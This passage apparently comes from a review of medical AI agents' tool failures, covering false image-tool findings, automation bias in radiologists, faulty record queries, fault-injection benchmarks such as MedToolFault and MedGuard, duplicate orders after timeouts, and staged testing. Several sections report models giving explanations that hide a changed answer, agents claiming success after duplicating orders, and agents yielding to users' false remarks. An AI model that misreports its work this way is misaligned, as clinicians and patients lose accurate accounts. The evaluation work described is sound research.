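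The stronger models' resistance to false findings is also less impressive because Sonnet 5 often didn't call the tool and Opus 5 seems to have largely disregarded it. Sonnet 5 called the tool, and so saw the false finding, on only eight of its 15 eligible questions, and it gave up its answer on three of those eight (37.5%). Opus 5 nearly always called the tool, but on 16 of 18 questions it gave the same answer whether the finding was true or false. Haiku 4.5 did this on four of 20. An agent that disregards its tool is hard to mislead but also gains little from correct results, like the agents in *ToolFailBench* that ignored them.

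This result also limits Zhang and colleagues' explanation. Opus 5 has fixed weights too, but a false tool output in its context rarely changed its answer. Models seem to differ a lot in how well they can disregard an input. Better image reading doesn't explain the difference, since without tools Haiku 4.5 was right most often (90%) and Opus 5 least often (72%).

Does a radiologist's authority explain the other column? Roy and colleagues are careful not to claim this, because the two conditions differed in more than the source:

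- The tool's finding came back as structured data after the model had asked for it. The remark arrived unasked, as ordinary text in the user's message.
- A model could avoid the tool's finding by not calling the tool, but it couldn't avoid the remark.
- The models may simply have been agreeing with the user, as chatbots often do, whatever the remark's source.

Two more conditions would distinguish these explanations: one where a tool's finding is pasted into the conversation, and one where the model uses a tool to retrieve a radiologist's finding. Roy and colleagues also list several weaknesses that affect the whole pilot. It used fewer than the planned maximum of 251 questions, all four models come from one company, and the models' reasoning settings differed. The tool also only simulated an image model, producing its false findings by reversing the correct answer.

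The models also could check the radiologist's remark only by looking at the image again. *RadAgent* (2026) describes a chest CT agent that had working tools when it received false hints in its prompt. It kept its correct answers 24.7 percentage points more often than CT-Chat, a single model without tools. The two systems differ in other ways too, but it makes sense that independent measurements would help an agent reject a false claim.

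### Explanations that leave out the change of mind

Roy and colleagues also used another language model to label the explanations that came with the abandoned answers. Eleven combinations of model and condition had at least one abandoned answer. In ten of them, no explanation mentioned a conflict with the tool or the radiologist. In the eleventh, two of 13 explanations did.

Most of the explanations cited the image instead. In one case, Opus 5 first wrote that both halves of the diaphragm had their normal dome shape and that nothing suggested overinflated lungs. After the false remark, it reported overinflated lungs and a diaphragm that had lost its normal dome shape. Someone who read only the second explanation would see a confident description, with no sign that the model had just described the same X-ray differently. The instruction to verify against the image reduced the number of abandoned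 answers, though not by enough to rule out chance, and the remaining explanations still never mentioned the conflict.

### Would a clinician catch the error?

Clinicians are prone to the same mistake. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on the standard breast-imaging scale, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

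| Radiologists | Rated correctly, right suggestion | Rated correctly, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures aren't directly comparable with Roy and colleagues'. The Claude models had committed to an answer before they received the false finding, while the radiologists saw the suggestion as they read the image. Every mammogram also came with a suggestion, so we don't know how the radiologists would have rated the same 12 images unaided. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, adds that the AI system was simulated, so the study measured how people respond to supposed AI advice rather than to a product in use.

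A newer study, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), includes the unaided comparison and used a commercial product. Ten readers from the UK's breast screening programme read 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with it. On the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. They also looked less intently at these cancers. However, on 14 healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked as suspicious, the readers did better with the AI, clearing 39% instead of 21%.

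In that study, a missing warning was more harmful than a false one, perhaps because the reader can at least examine a false mark and dismiss it. But this may depend on the reader's experience. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), false AI findings cut the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable from 63.3% to 23.3%, while the share stayed at 63.3% for very experienced readers.

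Clinician review is therefore a weaker safeguard than it sounds. If an agent passes on ten false findings, a reviewer who corrects 80% of them would leave two uncorrected. A reviewer who does only as well as the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study did when given wrong suggestions would leave five or six. The agent's explanation may make this worse, since it can describe image details that support the false finding and omit the agent's earlier uncertainty.

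Some simple changes should help, although none of these studies tested them. The clinician could read the image before seeing the agent's answer. The harness could record what the model would answer without the tools, as Roy and colleagues did, and flag any case where a tool output changed the answer. It could also show the outline on the image along with the ratio. A clinician who wants the agent's second opinion should probably ask for it before typing their own impression, since the Claude models usually agreed with a radiologist's remark even when it was wrong.

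### Tools that fail on different images

If image tools make different mistakes, an agent can use one to correct another. Gan and colleagues, who trained a controller to weigh several chest X-ray tools for each patient, describe the possible benefit as a gap between two error rates:

$$\Delta = R_{\text{single}} - R_{\text{ideal}}.$$

$R_{\text{single}}$ is the error rate if the agent uses the best single tool for every patient, and $R_{\text{ideal}}$ is the error rate if it combines the tools in the best possible way for each case. Suppose tool A is right on 75 of 100 X-rays, tool B on 70, and both on 55. At least one is right on 75 + 70 − 55 = 90. Always using tool A gives 25 errors, while choosing a correct tool whenever there is one gives 10, so the gap between the two rates is 15 percentage points.

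The example flatters the ideal policy, which in the formal definition sees only the image, the question and the tools' outputs, not the answer.

Gan and colleagues compared several ways of using six tools on six sets of chest X-rays. The figures are averages.

| Method | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Best single tool, CheXzero | 0.747 | 0.510 |
| Best tool for each disease | 0.734 | 0.518 |
| Majority vote, ties count as disease | 0.709 | 0.497 |
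| Majority vote, ties count as no disease | 0.776 | 0.528 |
| Trained controller | 0.822 | 0.578 |

Simple voting captured some of the benefit, and the trained controller was about five points more accurate than voting. Its lead averaged about six points on the two datasets that supplied its training images and about four points on the other four datasets, so some but not all of what it learned carried over to new hospitals.

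Choosing the best tool for each disease in advance scored about 0.80 on the two datasets used for training but only 0.492 on the RSNA pneumonia images. One of the tools, CheXagent, dropped similarly, from 0.808 on one of those datasets to 0.492 on RSNA. A hospital can't assume that the tool with the best published score will work best on its own patients.

Most of the benefit came from the first few tools. On three of the datasets, average accuracy rose from 70.3% with one tool to 77.6% with three, but only to 77.8% with six. The emphasis on disagreements also helped. When Gan and colleagues stopped showing the controller extra cases where the tools disagreed, its F1 score on those three datasets fell from 0.558 to 0.513. Removing the reward for overruling a wrong majority lowered the score from 0.558 to 0.539.

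*Which Tool Response Should I Trust?* more directly measures how well an agent chooses between conflicting tools. Its agent had two image models that answered multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. When the models disagreed and one was right, choosing at random would pick the right one half the time. The agent chose correctly in 54.0% of these cases without training and 63.8% with it, so even the trained agent sided with the wrong model more than a third of the time. In one example, the untrained agent chose the wrong model, probably because that model gave a longer explanation.

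A hospital that buys a commercial model usually can't retrain it as Gan and colleagues did, so for most hospitals a separate checker like Zhang and colleagues' is more practical. Neither method helps much when every tool misses the same tumour, because the tools agree and produce no outline to compare with the image.

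## What happens when a record query or update fails?

A failed query often looks successful because the database returns an ordinary value that is the answer to a slightly different question. When an update fails, the agent may not be able to tell whether the record has changed.

### From a question to a query

To look up a patient's latest creatinine, an agent has to specify the patient, the test and which result it wants if there are several. In SQL, the apixaban agent might write:

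```sql
SELECT value
FROM lab_results
WHERE patient_id = 'S1234567'
  AND test = 'creatinine'
LIMIT 1;
```

This query runs without an error and has the right patient and test. But it doesn't ask for the newest result, so the database can return either of the two on file. If it returns last year's 1.2 mg/dL instead of today's 1.6, the agent will recommend twice the correct dose of apixaban. Adding `ORDER BY taken_at DESC` before the last line would put the newest result first. A FHIR search can go wrong in the same way:

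```
Observation?patient=S1234567&code=CR&_count=1
```

Here the missing part is `&_sort=-date`.

The agent also has to know how the hospital stores its data. Lee, Bach and colleagues (2025), in *FHIR-AgentBench*, tested this with 2,931 questions about real, de-identified patients. The average record was about 3 million tokens long, far too much for the models' input, so the agents had to search it. These three searches all ran normally:

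| Question | What went wrong | Agent's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| When was the breathing rate first below 23 today? | The agent used the standard LOINC code, but the hospital used its own | No result | 2:00 a.m. |
| How many ostomy output measurements are there since 3 December? | It searched Procedure entries, but the measurements were Observations | 0 | 68 |
| How often did doctors prescribe famotidine during the last stay? | It looked for the drug's name in the orders, which only pointed to separate Medication entries | 0 | 1 |

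An agent can't treat every empty result as a mistake, because about 24% of the questions had no matching data. Before it reports "none", though, it could repeat the search without the code to see what the record contains. The best agent, which used OpenAI's o4-mini, answered 50% of the questions correctly, but only 20% when it couldn't write programs to filter the results.

### Three errors in MedAgentBench runs

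Two internal medicine physicians wrote MedAgentBench's 300 tasks, which cover 100 patients with 785,207 record entries. Half test queries and half test actions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, the best model in Jiang and colleagues' original test, completed 85% of the query tasks but only 54% of the action tasks. *Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports that a redesigned agent with GPT-4.1 had reached 91% overall by 2026.

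Mantravadi, Dalmia and Mukherji (2026), in *ART*, examined failed MedAgentBench runs and found three main kinds of error:

- **Retrieval:** the agent reported that there was no recent potassium result when there was one, or returned an older result because its query didn't sort by date.
- **Aggregation:** the agent found the right entries but calculated the wrong average, by leaving out readings or getting the arithmetic wrong.
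- **Thresholds:** the agent had the right value but misjudged whether it was low enough to treat.

Each error can change an order. In one MedAgentBench task, the agent must order 10 mEq of potassium for every 0.1 mEq/L that the patient's level is below 3.5. A patient at 3.2 should get 30 mEq. If the agent retrieves an earlier value of 3.4, it will order 10 mEq, and if it treats 3.2 as close enough to normal, it will order nothing. Using the wrong time window can also change an average. Glucose readings of 180, 210 and 240 mg/dL average 210, but mistakenly including a reading of 330 from 25 hours ago raises the 24-hour average to 240.

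Mantravadi and colleagues then wrote 200 new tasks for each kind of error and tested two models from 2024.

| Task | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Find a result, original prompt | 42.5% | 54.5% |
| Find a result, prompt says to sort by date | 100% | 100% |
| Average over 24 hours | 28% | 64% |
| Apply a threshold, then act | 32% | 38% |

The retrieval problem was therefore easy to fix. A hospital could also build the sorting into a "latest result" tool, so that it doesn't depend on the model. The database could calculate averages too.

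The threshold scores are harder to interpret. Some tasks ask the agent to order treatment "if clinically low" without giving a cut-off, so a model can fail by using a reasonable cut-off that differs from the one used for scoring. The original error analysis also counts nine "potassium" cases as errors because agents judged values of 2.0 to 2.2 mg/dL to be "not low". Laboratories don't normally report potassium in mg/dL, and a potassium of 2.0 mEq/L would be dangerously low. The unit and the values fit magnesium, for which this range is usually normal, so the agents may have been right.

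### Physicians asking their own questions

A newer model still makes many query errors when clinicians ask questions in their own words. In *Conversational Interaction for LLM-Based Clinical Text-to-SQL* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026), 14 physicians asked GPT-5.4 questions about a hospital database, and the model wrote the SQL. The researchers could judge 186 of the results, of which 134 (72%) were correct.

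About a third of the 52 errors came from matching names. For example, a search for drug names containing "epinephrine" also finds norepinephrine, which is a different drug. Other queries counted admissions instead of patients. Some matched drug orders to administrations only if their times were identical, which discarded most valid matches. About a quarter of the wrong results repeated a mistake from earlier in the conversation, such as a wrongly defined group of patients.

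All 14 physicians still preferred the system overall to a version that answered one question at a time, and ten trusted its results more. The system asked them what they meant after 24.8% of their own questions but only 1.8% of the prepared ones. Benchmarks with carefully worded questions therefore leave out much of the ambiguity of real use.

Running the same query again is only a partial check. GPT-5.4 answered 45 prepared questions five times each, and got 33% of them exactly right in all five attempts and 42% in none. Another option is to review the SQL before it runs. *SCARE* (Lee, Chay and Choi, 2025) tested such reviewers and found a trade-off between correcting faulty queries and recognising questions that the database can't answer.

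### When the query is right but the result is wrong

In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) tested data-analysis agents on small made-up tables about sales, campaigns, inventory and clinics, most with fewer than ten rows. The agent's code ran correctly, but software altered the result before the agent received it. For example, the result might give the highest revenue correctly but attach it to the wrong store. The original table stayed intact, so the agent could always check the result against it.

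Tao and Yin ran 118 tasks with a GPT model in three agent frameworks. Altering the results lowered success from 99% to 67%, from 98% to 59%, and from 92% to 66%. On 34 numerical tasks in the first framework, success fell from 100% to 32% with GPT-5.4-mini and to 68% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Checking whether a number is plausible doesn't catch a swapped label, because the number is correct.

Starting again helped a lot, but mainly because the fault occurred only once. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded on 89% of altered tasks with a single attempt, and on 100% when it started again and gave its second answer. When the second attempt was asked to verify the first answer, success was only 90%. In a separate test on public tables, all 48 fresh attempts succeeded when the second set of results was clean, and none of 48 succeeded when it was also corrupted.

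Repeating a creatinine query will correct a temporary connection error, but not a result that the laboratory filed under the wrong patient. When Tao and Yin allowed faults to recur, agents checked and still chose the wrong answer in 101 of 1,572 runs. In 78 of those runs, every follow-up check also returned altered data.

### A finished analysis with 184 eyes missing

The agent can also make an error of this kind in its own code. In *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 data on 7,802 eyes treated for wet macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision. Experts compared its work with a published analysis of the same data. Nine of the 27 runs only proposed research questions, and 17 of the other 18 produced a complete analysis.

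In nine runs, Claude received the study's aims and wrote its own plan. Seven of these runs analysed 5,794 eyes for the first outcome instead of the correct 5,978. In at least six of the seven, the cause was a strict inequality ("greater than" or "less than") that wrongly excluded the boundary value. The code produced no error message, and the mistake was not apparent from the main result, because the median time to reach good vision was 2.03 or 2.04 years in every completed run.

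Giving Claude a detailed plan mostly fixed this but led to another error. Claude included the number of injections in a statistical model, although the plan said to leave it out and explained why. The model estimated how strongly better vision at the start predicted reaching good vision later. The published hazard ratio was 1.43, meaning that patients who could read five more letters on an eye chart at the start reached good vision at a 43% higher rate. Four of the eight completed runs gave 1.22 to 1.26 instead.

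In one run, the agent got the direction of another finding wrong. It reported that patients who started with better vision kept good vision for a shorter time, called this paradoxical, and interpreted it confidently. Its code had also split the data into too many rows, which made its statistical model score higher than the published one at ranking patients (0.867 against 0.749). A reviewer who looked only at the score might have preferred the faulty analysis.

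Wu and colleagues recommend checking the code line by line, especially who is included and which variables enter each model. They also found weaknesses in the published analysis, which didn't account for two eyes belonging to the same patient. Matching its results is therefore good evidence of a faithful reproduction but doesn't prove that the method was right.

### Six faults in a simulated hospital record

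MedAgentBench doesn't carry out writes, so it can't show what a failed update does to the record. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that in their repeated MedAgentBench runs, the agent sent some orders to an address that the real record server would reject, but received a message that they had succeeded.

Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MedToolFault and MedGuard*, therefore carried out the writes and checked the record afterwards. Their benchmark, MedToolFault, has 255 test tasks from MedAgentBench, 60 of which require a change to the record. It uses fault injection, with six kinds of fault:

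| Fault | What the agent encounters | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Changed interface | The server rejects the usual name for the patient field, though its documentation gives the new one | 152 |
| Temporary failure | The server replies that it is unavailable | 255 |
| Stale data | An outdated result comes back | 71 |
| Wrong patient | Other patients' entries come back | 104 |
| Conflicting sources | A preliminary stored value contradicts the final one | 104 |
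| Unclear write | A request times out, and the server has saved the order in half the cases | 120 |

A run counts as a safe success only if the answer is correct ($A$), the record contains every required change ($S$), and the agent has made no forbidden change ($U$):

$$Y = \mathbf{1}\{A \wedge S \wedge \neg U\}.$$

Forbidden changes include duplicate orders, unnecessary orders and orders for the wrong patient. Leaving out a required order makes the run a failure but doesn't count as an "unsafe state". An agent that never writes anything would have no unsafe states, so the two measures have to be read together.

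Zhan and colleagues tested eight small open models, the largest with 14 billion parameters. They ran one of them, Qwen3-8B, both with and without its "thinking" mode, in which it reasons before answering, for a total of nine configurations. On tasks that each configuration could solve without faults, unguarded agents failed in 32.2% to 67.8% of the runs with faults.

### Did the server save the order?

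Suppose an agent orders apixaban and the request times out. The agent gets the same error message whether the server saved the order but its reply was lost, or the server never processed the order.

| Agent's next step | Server saved the order | Server didn't save it |
|---|---|---|
| Send it again | Two orders | One order |
| Stop | One order | No order |
| Check the record, then decide | One order | One order |

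If the server has saved the order in 70% of timeouts, an agent that always retries will duplicate 70% of these orders, and one that always stops will omit 30%. Checking whether the order was saved before retrying avoids both errors, provided that a saved order is visible when the agent checks.

MedToolFault has 60 cases in which the server had saved the order and 60 in which it hadn't. In the saved-order cases, Qwen3-8B in thinking mode created 51 duplicates with an ordinary retry policy, five when left to itself, and none with MedGuard, the safeguard that Zhan and colleagues developed. It created no duplicates in the unsaved-order cases under any of these three setups. With MedGuard, no model configuration created a duplicate in the saved-order cases, but they didn't necessarily all complete the task. Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4-mini created no duplicates even without MedGuard, although they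 performed poorly overall.

Agents also face such situations without anyone injecting a fault. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) studied general-purpose agents whose code failed after making only some of its changes. They estimate that 24.6% of these failures led to a harmful recovery. Two thirds of the harmful recoveries duplicated something, while the rest deleted the user's data or made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. Software that looks only for repeated calls would have found 41% of the harm.

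### How MedGuard checks reads and writes

MedGuard is software that sits between the agent and its tools. When the agent reads from the record, MedGuard fetches the authoritative version, collects any further pages of results, and checks that the entries have the right patient and code. It keeps only final or corrected results. It also retries requests that fail temporarily, up to a limit, and looks up changed field names in the server's documentation.

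For a new order, it works like this:

1. Before sending the order, MedGuard searches the record for equivalent ones and notes their identifiers.
2. It sends the order.
3. If the outcome is unclear, it repeats the search.
4. If exactly one new equivalent order has appeared, it treats the order as saved and doesn't resend it.
5. If none has appeared, it sends the order once more.
6. If several have appeared or the search fails, it leaves the outcome unresolved.

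The table shows safe success rates in percent. The last column is the average gain, in percentage points, on tasks that the same configuration had solved without faults.

| Model | No faults, unguarded | Faults, unguarded | Faults, with MedGuard | Gain on solvable tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 73.3 | 51.2 | 75.9 | 20.4 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 70.2 | 47.5 | 75.6 | 21.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.1 | 29.5 | 52.6 | 41.7 |
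| Qwen2.5-14B | 40.0 | 25.3 | 32.6 | 13.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, not thinking | 52.9 | 22.8 | 43.4 | 44.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 87.8 | 44.8 | 88.6 | 46.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.3 | 7.6 | 13.5 | 20.2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 59.2 | 37.5 | 46.0 | 15.8 |
| Phi-4-mini | 23.5 | 6.7 | 14.1 | 32.5 |

The gains of 14 to 47 points look less impressive for the weakest models. Llama solved only 34 of the 255 tasks without faults, so its 20-point gain applies to few tasks.

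Telling the agent what to check worked less well than MedGuard for three of the four models tested. Zhan and colleagues gave each model the same tools and a checklist covering patient identity, evidence and unclear writes. Ministral's success rate with faults rose from 49.0% to 59.9% with the checklist and to 79.4% with MedGuard. Qwen3.5's fell slightly with the checklist, from 53.8% to 51.2%, but reached 71.8% with MedGuard. For Llama, MedGuard had no clear advantage over the checklist.

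### Where the guard falls short

More safe successes didn't always mean fewer unsafe states. In the 202 faulted runs per configuration that required a change to the record, the number of unsafe states with MedGuard fell from 67 to 5 for Gemma and from 36 to 13 for Qwen3.5. But it rose from 125 to 174 for Llama and from 22 to 71 for Phi, and Qwen3-8B in thinking mode and Qwen2.5-14B also got worse. MedGuard can check whether an order has arrived, but not whether the patient needs it. Perhaps it helped some agents get past a failed read, and they then wrote the wrong order.

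A guard can also look safe because the agent gets less done. In an additional set of tasks based on outside data, MedGuard cut Qwen3.5's unsafe states from 12 to zero, but successes also fell, from 481 to 297 out of 732. MedGuard had replaced the server's detailed error messages with a generic one, and the agent kept repeating invalid requests that it might otherwise have corrected. Zhan and colleagues didn't test a version that passed on the original messages.

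MedGuard's method for handling writes with unclear outcomes assumes that a saved order is visible immediately and that nobody else is placing the same order. Zhan and colleagues tested the first assumption by temporarily hiding the saved order from MedGuard's search. Four models using MedGuard (Qwen3.5, Ministral, Llama and GPT-OSS-20B) each failed all 60 cases. Under the procedure above, MedGuard would find no new order and send another. When a second program placed an equivalent order at the same time, GPT-OSS succeeded in 60 of 120 cases with MedGuard and three without it.

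### Frontier models and delayed requests

Zhan and colleagues didn't test any frontier models, and the closest evidence on those comes from outside medicine. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested nine recent models in September, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on simulated services such as billing, email and support tickets. The models had instructions to do everything exactly once.

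When the service had completed a request but its reply was lost, the six frontier models created a duplicate in 0.5% of cases, because they nearly always checked before retrying. When the request was delayed and took effect 90 seconds later, they created duplicates in 56% of cases, because they checked too early, found nothing and tried again. The rate with delayed requests was 25% for GPT-6 Astra and 68% for Claude Opus 5.5.

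Li proves that checking alone can't solve this problem unless there is a known limit on the delay:

1. Compare a request that is lost for good with one that is only delayed.
2. Until the delayed request takes effect, every search gives the same result in both cases.
3. An agent that always completes the task after a lost request must send it again at some point.
4. It will do the same after a delayed request, because it has no way to tell the difference. If the delay is long enough, the first request then takes effect as well.

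Waiting helps if the delay is short and predictable. With the 90-second delay, software that waited two minutes before checking got 99% of cases right. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, software that waited an hour got only 84% right. An hour could also be too long for an urgent drug.

A better solution is an idempotency key, a unique label that the agent attaches to a request. The server carries out only one request per key, so a retry with the same key is safe whether the first request was lost, saved or delayed. When Li made keys available for every type of write, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates occurred when an agent left the key off its first attempt or changed it for the retry.

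Even the wording of the tool's output can affect whether a model reuses a valid key. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) offered GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, a second key that it didn't need. Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the extra key was labelled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was labelled "Candidate recovery key". The larger GPT-5.6 models reused the valid key every time. The harness could remove this risk by assigning the keys itself.

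Clinicians can't rely on the agent to report a duplicate. In 90% of Li's cases with a duplicate, the agent said it had completed the task. When the frontier models had no way to check the outcome, they usually asked a human operator and created duplicates in 13% of cases, compared with about 30% when they could look up the result themselves but had no key.

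## How should an agent be tested before clinical use?

A hospital should test an agent in stages, starting with each tool by itself and ending with a trial in which some clinicians use the agent and others don't. An agent can report success after creating a duplicate order, so testers need to check its tool calls and the patient record as well as its answers.

| Test | Question it answers |
|---|---|
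| Each tool on local data | Does the tool return the right result for this hospital's patients? |
| Routing and arguments | Does the agent call suitable tools with the right inputs? |
| Whole agent against two comparisons | Do the tools improve the answers, and how much accuracy does the agent lose by choosing them itself? |
| Fault injection | What does the agent do when a tool fails or returns something false? |
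| Repeated runs | Does the same case get the same answer each time? |
| Silent running | Does the agent work on live data, while nobody acts on its output? |
| Controlled trial | Do clinicians make better decisions with it, and do patients benefit? |

The early tests need few resources, and they help explain later failures. If the creatinine search returns old results, there is little point in studying how the agent reasons about them. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* proposes a similar sequence for models that choose heart-rhythm drugs: retrospective development, validation at other sites, silent running, an early study with clinicians, a randomised trial and monitoring in use. An agent needs extra tests before silent running because its tools and its controller can fail separately.

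### Tools, routing and arguments

Testers can call each tool without a language model and compare the results with a manual reading of the chart. The test patients should include difficult cases, such as a patient with no creatinine result, one with results in µmol/L, and one whose preliminary result the laboratory later corrected. The data should come from the hospital that will use the agent, because a search that works with another hospital's codes may find nothing in its records.

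The routing test then compares the agent's calls with those that experts would accept. Suppose the test contains $N$ decision points, at each of which the agent either picks a tool or decides to call none. If $t_i$ is its choice at point $i$ and $T_i$ is the set of acceptable choices, then

$$\text{tool-selection accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[t_i \in T_i].$$

Argument accuracy covers only the calls that went to an acceptable tool:

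$$\text{argument accuracy} = \frac{\text{calls to an acceptable tool with every argument right}}{\text{calls to an acceptable tool}}.$$

An agent can score well on both tool choice and arguments and still make errors that affect many patients. If 200 apixaban cases need four lookups each, there are 800 decision points. An agent that picks the right tool at 784 of them scores 98% on tool choice, and if 776 of those calls have the right arguments, it scores 99% on arguments. But the 24 incorrect lookups could belong to 24 different patients, or 12% of the total. A test report should therefore also give the share of cases in which every call was right.

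Tests should include some questions that the model can't answer from memory. *EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026) uses 65 questions from Cochrane reviews (systematic summaries of medical evidence) published between July and October 2026, after the published training cut-offs of the major commercial models. Four open-weight agents failed in 2.3% of answers when they had read the relevant review, and in 29.8% when they had never retrieved it. Harder questions may also be harder to search for, which could explain some of this gap. Gumus wrote the scoring criteria, and physicians are still reviewing them.

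Testers also need the log of tool calls to find unnecessary ones, which can expose private data without affecting the answer. *Accessed, never disclosed* (2026) planted markers in patient data and looked for "silent access", where an agent opened the data but the marker didn't appear in its final answer.

### Why one reference trajectory isn't enough

A reference trajectory is one correct way to solve a case, and there are often others. Suppose the reference for the apixaban patient looks up the drug name, the creatinine, the label and the current medicines, in that order. An agent that starts with the current medicines and then does the other three in order makes the same four calls, but if the grader compares the two lists position by position, the agent scores zero out of four. Another agent might get the creatinine by fetching all the patient's laboratory results in one call, and never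 use the creatinine search.

The grader can avoid most of this by accepting several tools for a step and enforcing the order only where one step depends on another. The agent has to identify the drug before it can find the label, but it can read the creatinine at any point before it works out the dose. In MedCTA, Claude Opus 4.6 did better than most models even though it never started the way the reference did.

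Another solution is to grade only the result. PhysicianBench checks what the agent has left in the record after each of 100 tasks. Liu and colleagues took these tasks from real consultations between primary care doctors and specialists. This method doesn't penalize an agent for taking an unusual route, but it also gives full credit for a lucky guess. A third method is to list what an agent must do on any sound route and what it must never do.

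### Right verdicts from bad investigations

*CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used such lists to test 16 systems, each combining a model and a harness. Clinicians wrote 25 scenarios, each a question about a patient's past care, and the researchers applied each one to 30 real, de-identified patients, making 750 cases. In each case, the agent could search the patient's record, run calculations and read a set of clinical guidelines. It had to answer "yes", "no", "lack of data" or "medically ambiguous".

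In one scenario, the agent must determine whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The answer is "yes" if a creatinine result in that window is at least 0.3 mg/dL above the patient's baseline, or at least 1.5 times the baseline. A single normal result could miss the peak, so "no" requires at least two results in the window, and the correct answer with only one normal result is "lack of data". If the patient is on long-term dialysis, the correct answer is "medically ambiguous", because the thresholds don't apply.

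Each scenario also has four to nine required actions and three to eight prohibited shortcuts, worth one or two points each. Treating the time when someone ordered a scan as the time of the scan is one such shortcut. The process score is

$$S = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\text{points earned} - \text{points lost}}{\text{points available}}\right),$$

so an agent that earns eight of ten points and takes one two-point shortcut scores 0.6. Chatrath and colleagues also report a stricter measure, defect-free accuracy, which counts a correct verdict only if the agent took no prohibited shortcut. The table shows six of the 16 systems, in percent.

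| Model | Accuracy | Defect-free accuracy | Firm answer when it should have deferred | Deferred when the record settled the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76.1 | 71.3 | 38.7 | 7.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.6 | 70.0 | 32.0 | 10.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 73.6 | 64.8 | 42.0 | 7.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.7 | 57.9 | 21.3 | 11.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 66.4 | 56.1 | 52.7 | 12.2 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 65.9 | 54.7 | 55.3 | 10.5 |

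Every system scored 4.8 to 14.8 points lower on the stricter measure. Gemini 3.1 Pro was almost as accurate as the leading systems, but its score dropped the most. About one in five of its correct verdicts relied on an investigation that the clinicians had prohibited.

All 16 systems also gave firm answers to cases that the evidence couldn't settle, from 21.3% to 55.3% of them. Chatrath and colleagues conclude that every system defers too rarely. The percentages imply that 150 cases called for deferral and 600 didn't. Opus 5 wrongly committed on 48 of the 150 and wrongly deferred on 63 of the 600. It may therefore have deferred too often overall, so deferring the wrong cases is at least as much of a problem as deferring too rarely.

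In one case, systems had to decide whether the record established what had triggered confusion in a patient with cirrhosis (severe scarring of the liver). In a blog post about the benchmark, Chatrath, Zhu and Xue (2026) explain that the patient had stopped taking a medicine and had abnormal electrolytes, both plausible triggers, but nobody had tested the fluid in the patient's abdomen for infection, the most dangerous possibility. The right verdict was therefore "lack of data". Thirteen systems gave a firm answer, and seven of them claimed the fluid was not infected. GPT-5.6 Sol pointed out the missing test but still answered "no". The three systems with the right verdict completed none of the required actions, so their answers were no better documented than the wrong ones.

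The reference verdicts are a weakness of the benchmark. Three models produced them, and clinicians decided only the 11 cases where all three disagreed. In a sample, clinicians agreed with the verdict in all 46 cases where the models were unanimous, but in only 18 of the 24 where the models split two to one. There were 183 split cases, so at that rate about 46 verdicts, or 6% of the benchmark, would differ from a clinician's. The clinicians also worked from the models' reports instead of the records. GPT-5.5 helped set the verdicts, graded much of the process and came first. Where Chatrath and colleagues checked the grading with several judges, they found no sign that it favoured GPT-5.5's own family of models.

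A system's average score over 25 scenarios is also a poor guide to its score on any one of them. Fourteen of the 16 systems were best, or tied for best, on at least one scenario. On a question about recovery from a diabetic emergency, scores ranged from 23% to 90%. A hospital that wants an agent for apixaban dosing should therefore test it on that task.

### What should the whole agent be compared with?

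Testers should compare the whole agent with at least two baselines. The first is the model alone, with the same patient facts in its prompt. Including those facts avoids the problem in Ferber and colleagues' study, where the model alone couldn't open the scans. The second is the same agent with the correct tool supplied at each step. If the model alone gets 88% of cases right, the agent 84%, and the agent with the correct tools supplied 93%, then the tools can add up to five percentage points, but the agent's errors in choosing tools lower its accuracy by nine. In that case, the developers should keep the tools and improve how the agent chooses them.

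Testers should also match the answers case by case. The share of correct answers spoiled, the $h$ of the break-even rule, is

$$h = \frac{\text{cases the model alone got right and the agent got wrong}}{\text{cases the model alone got right}}.$$

In 300 cases, a drop in accuracy from 88% to 84% means 252 right answers instead of 264. The agent could have made 24 right answers wrong and corrected 12 wrong ones, so $h$ would be 24/264, or 9%. It could also have made only 12 right answers wrong and corrected none. If the agent has a filter that withholds doubtful tool outputs, a third comparison should withhold the same number of outputs at random.

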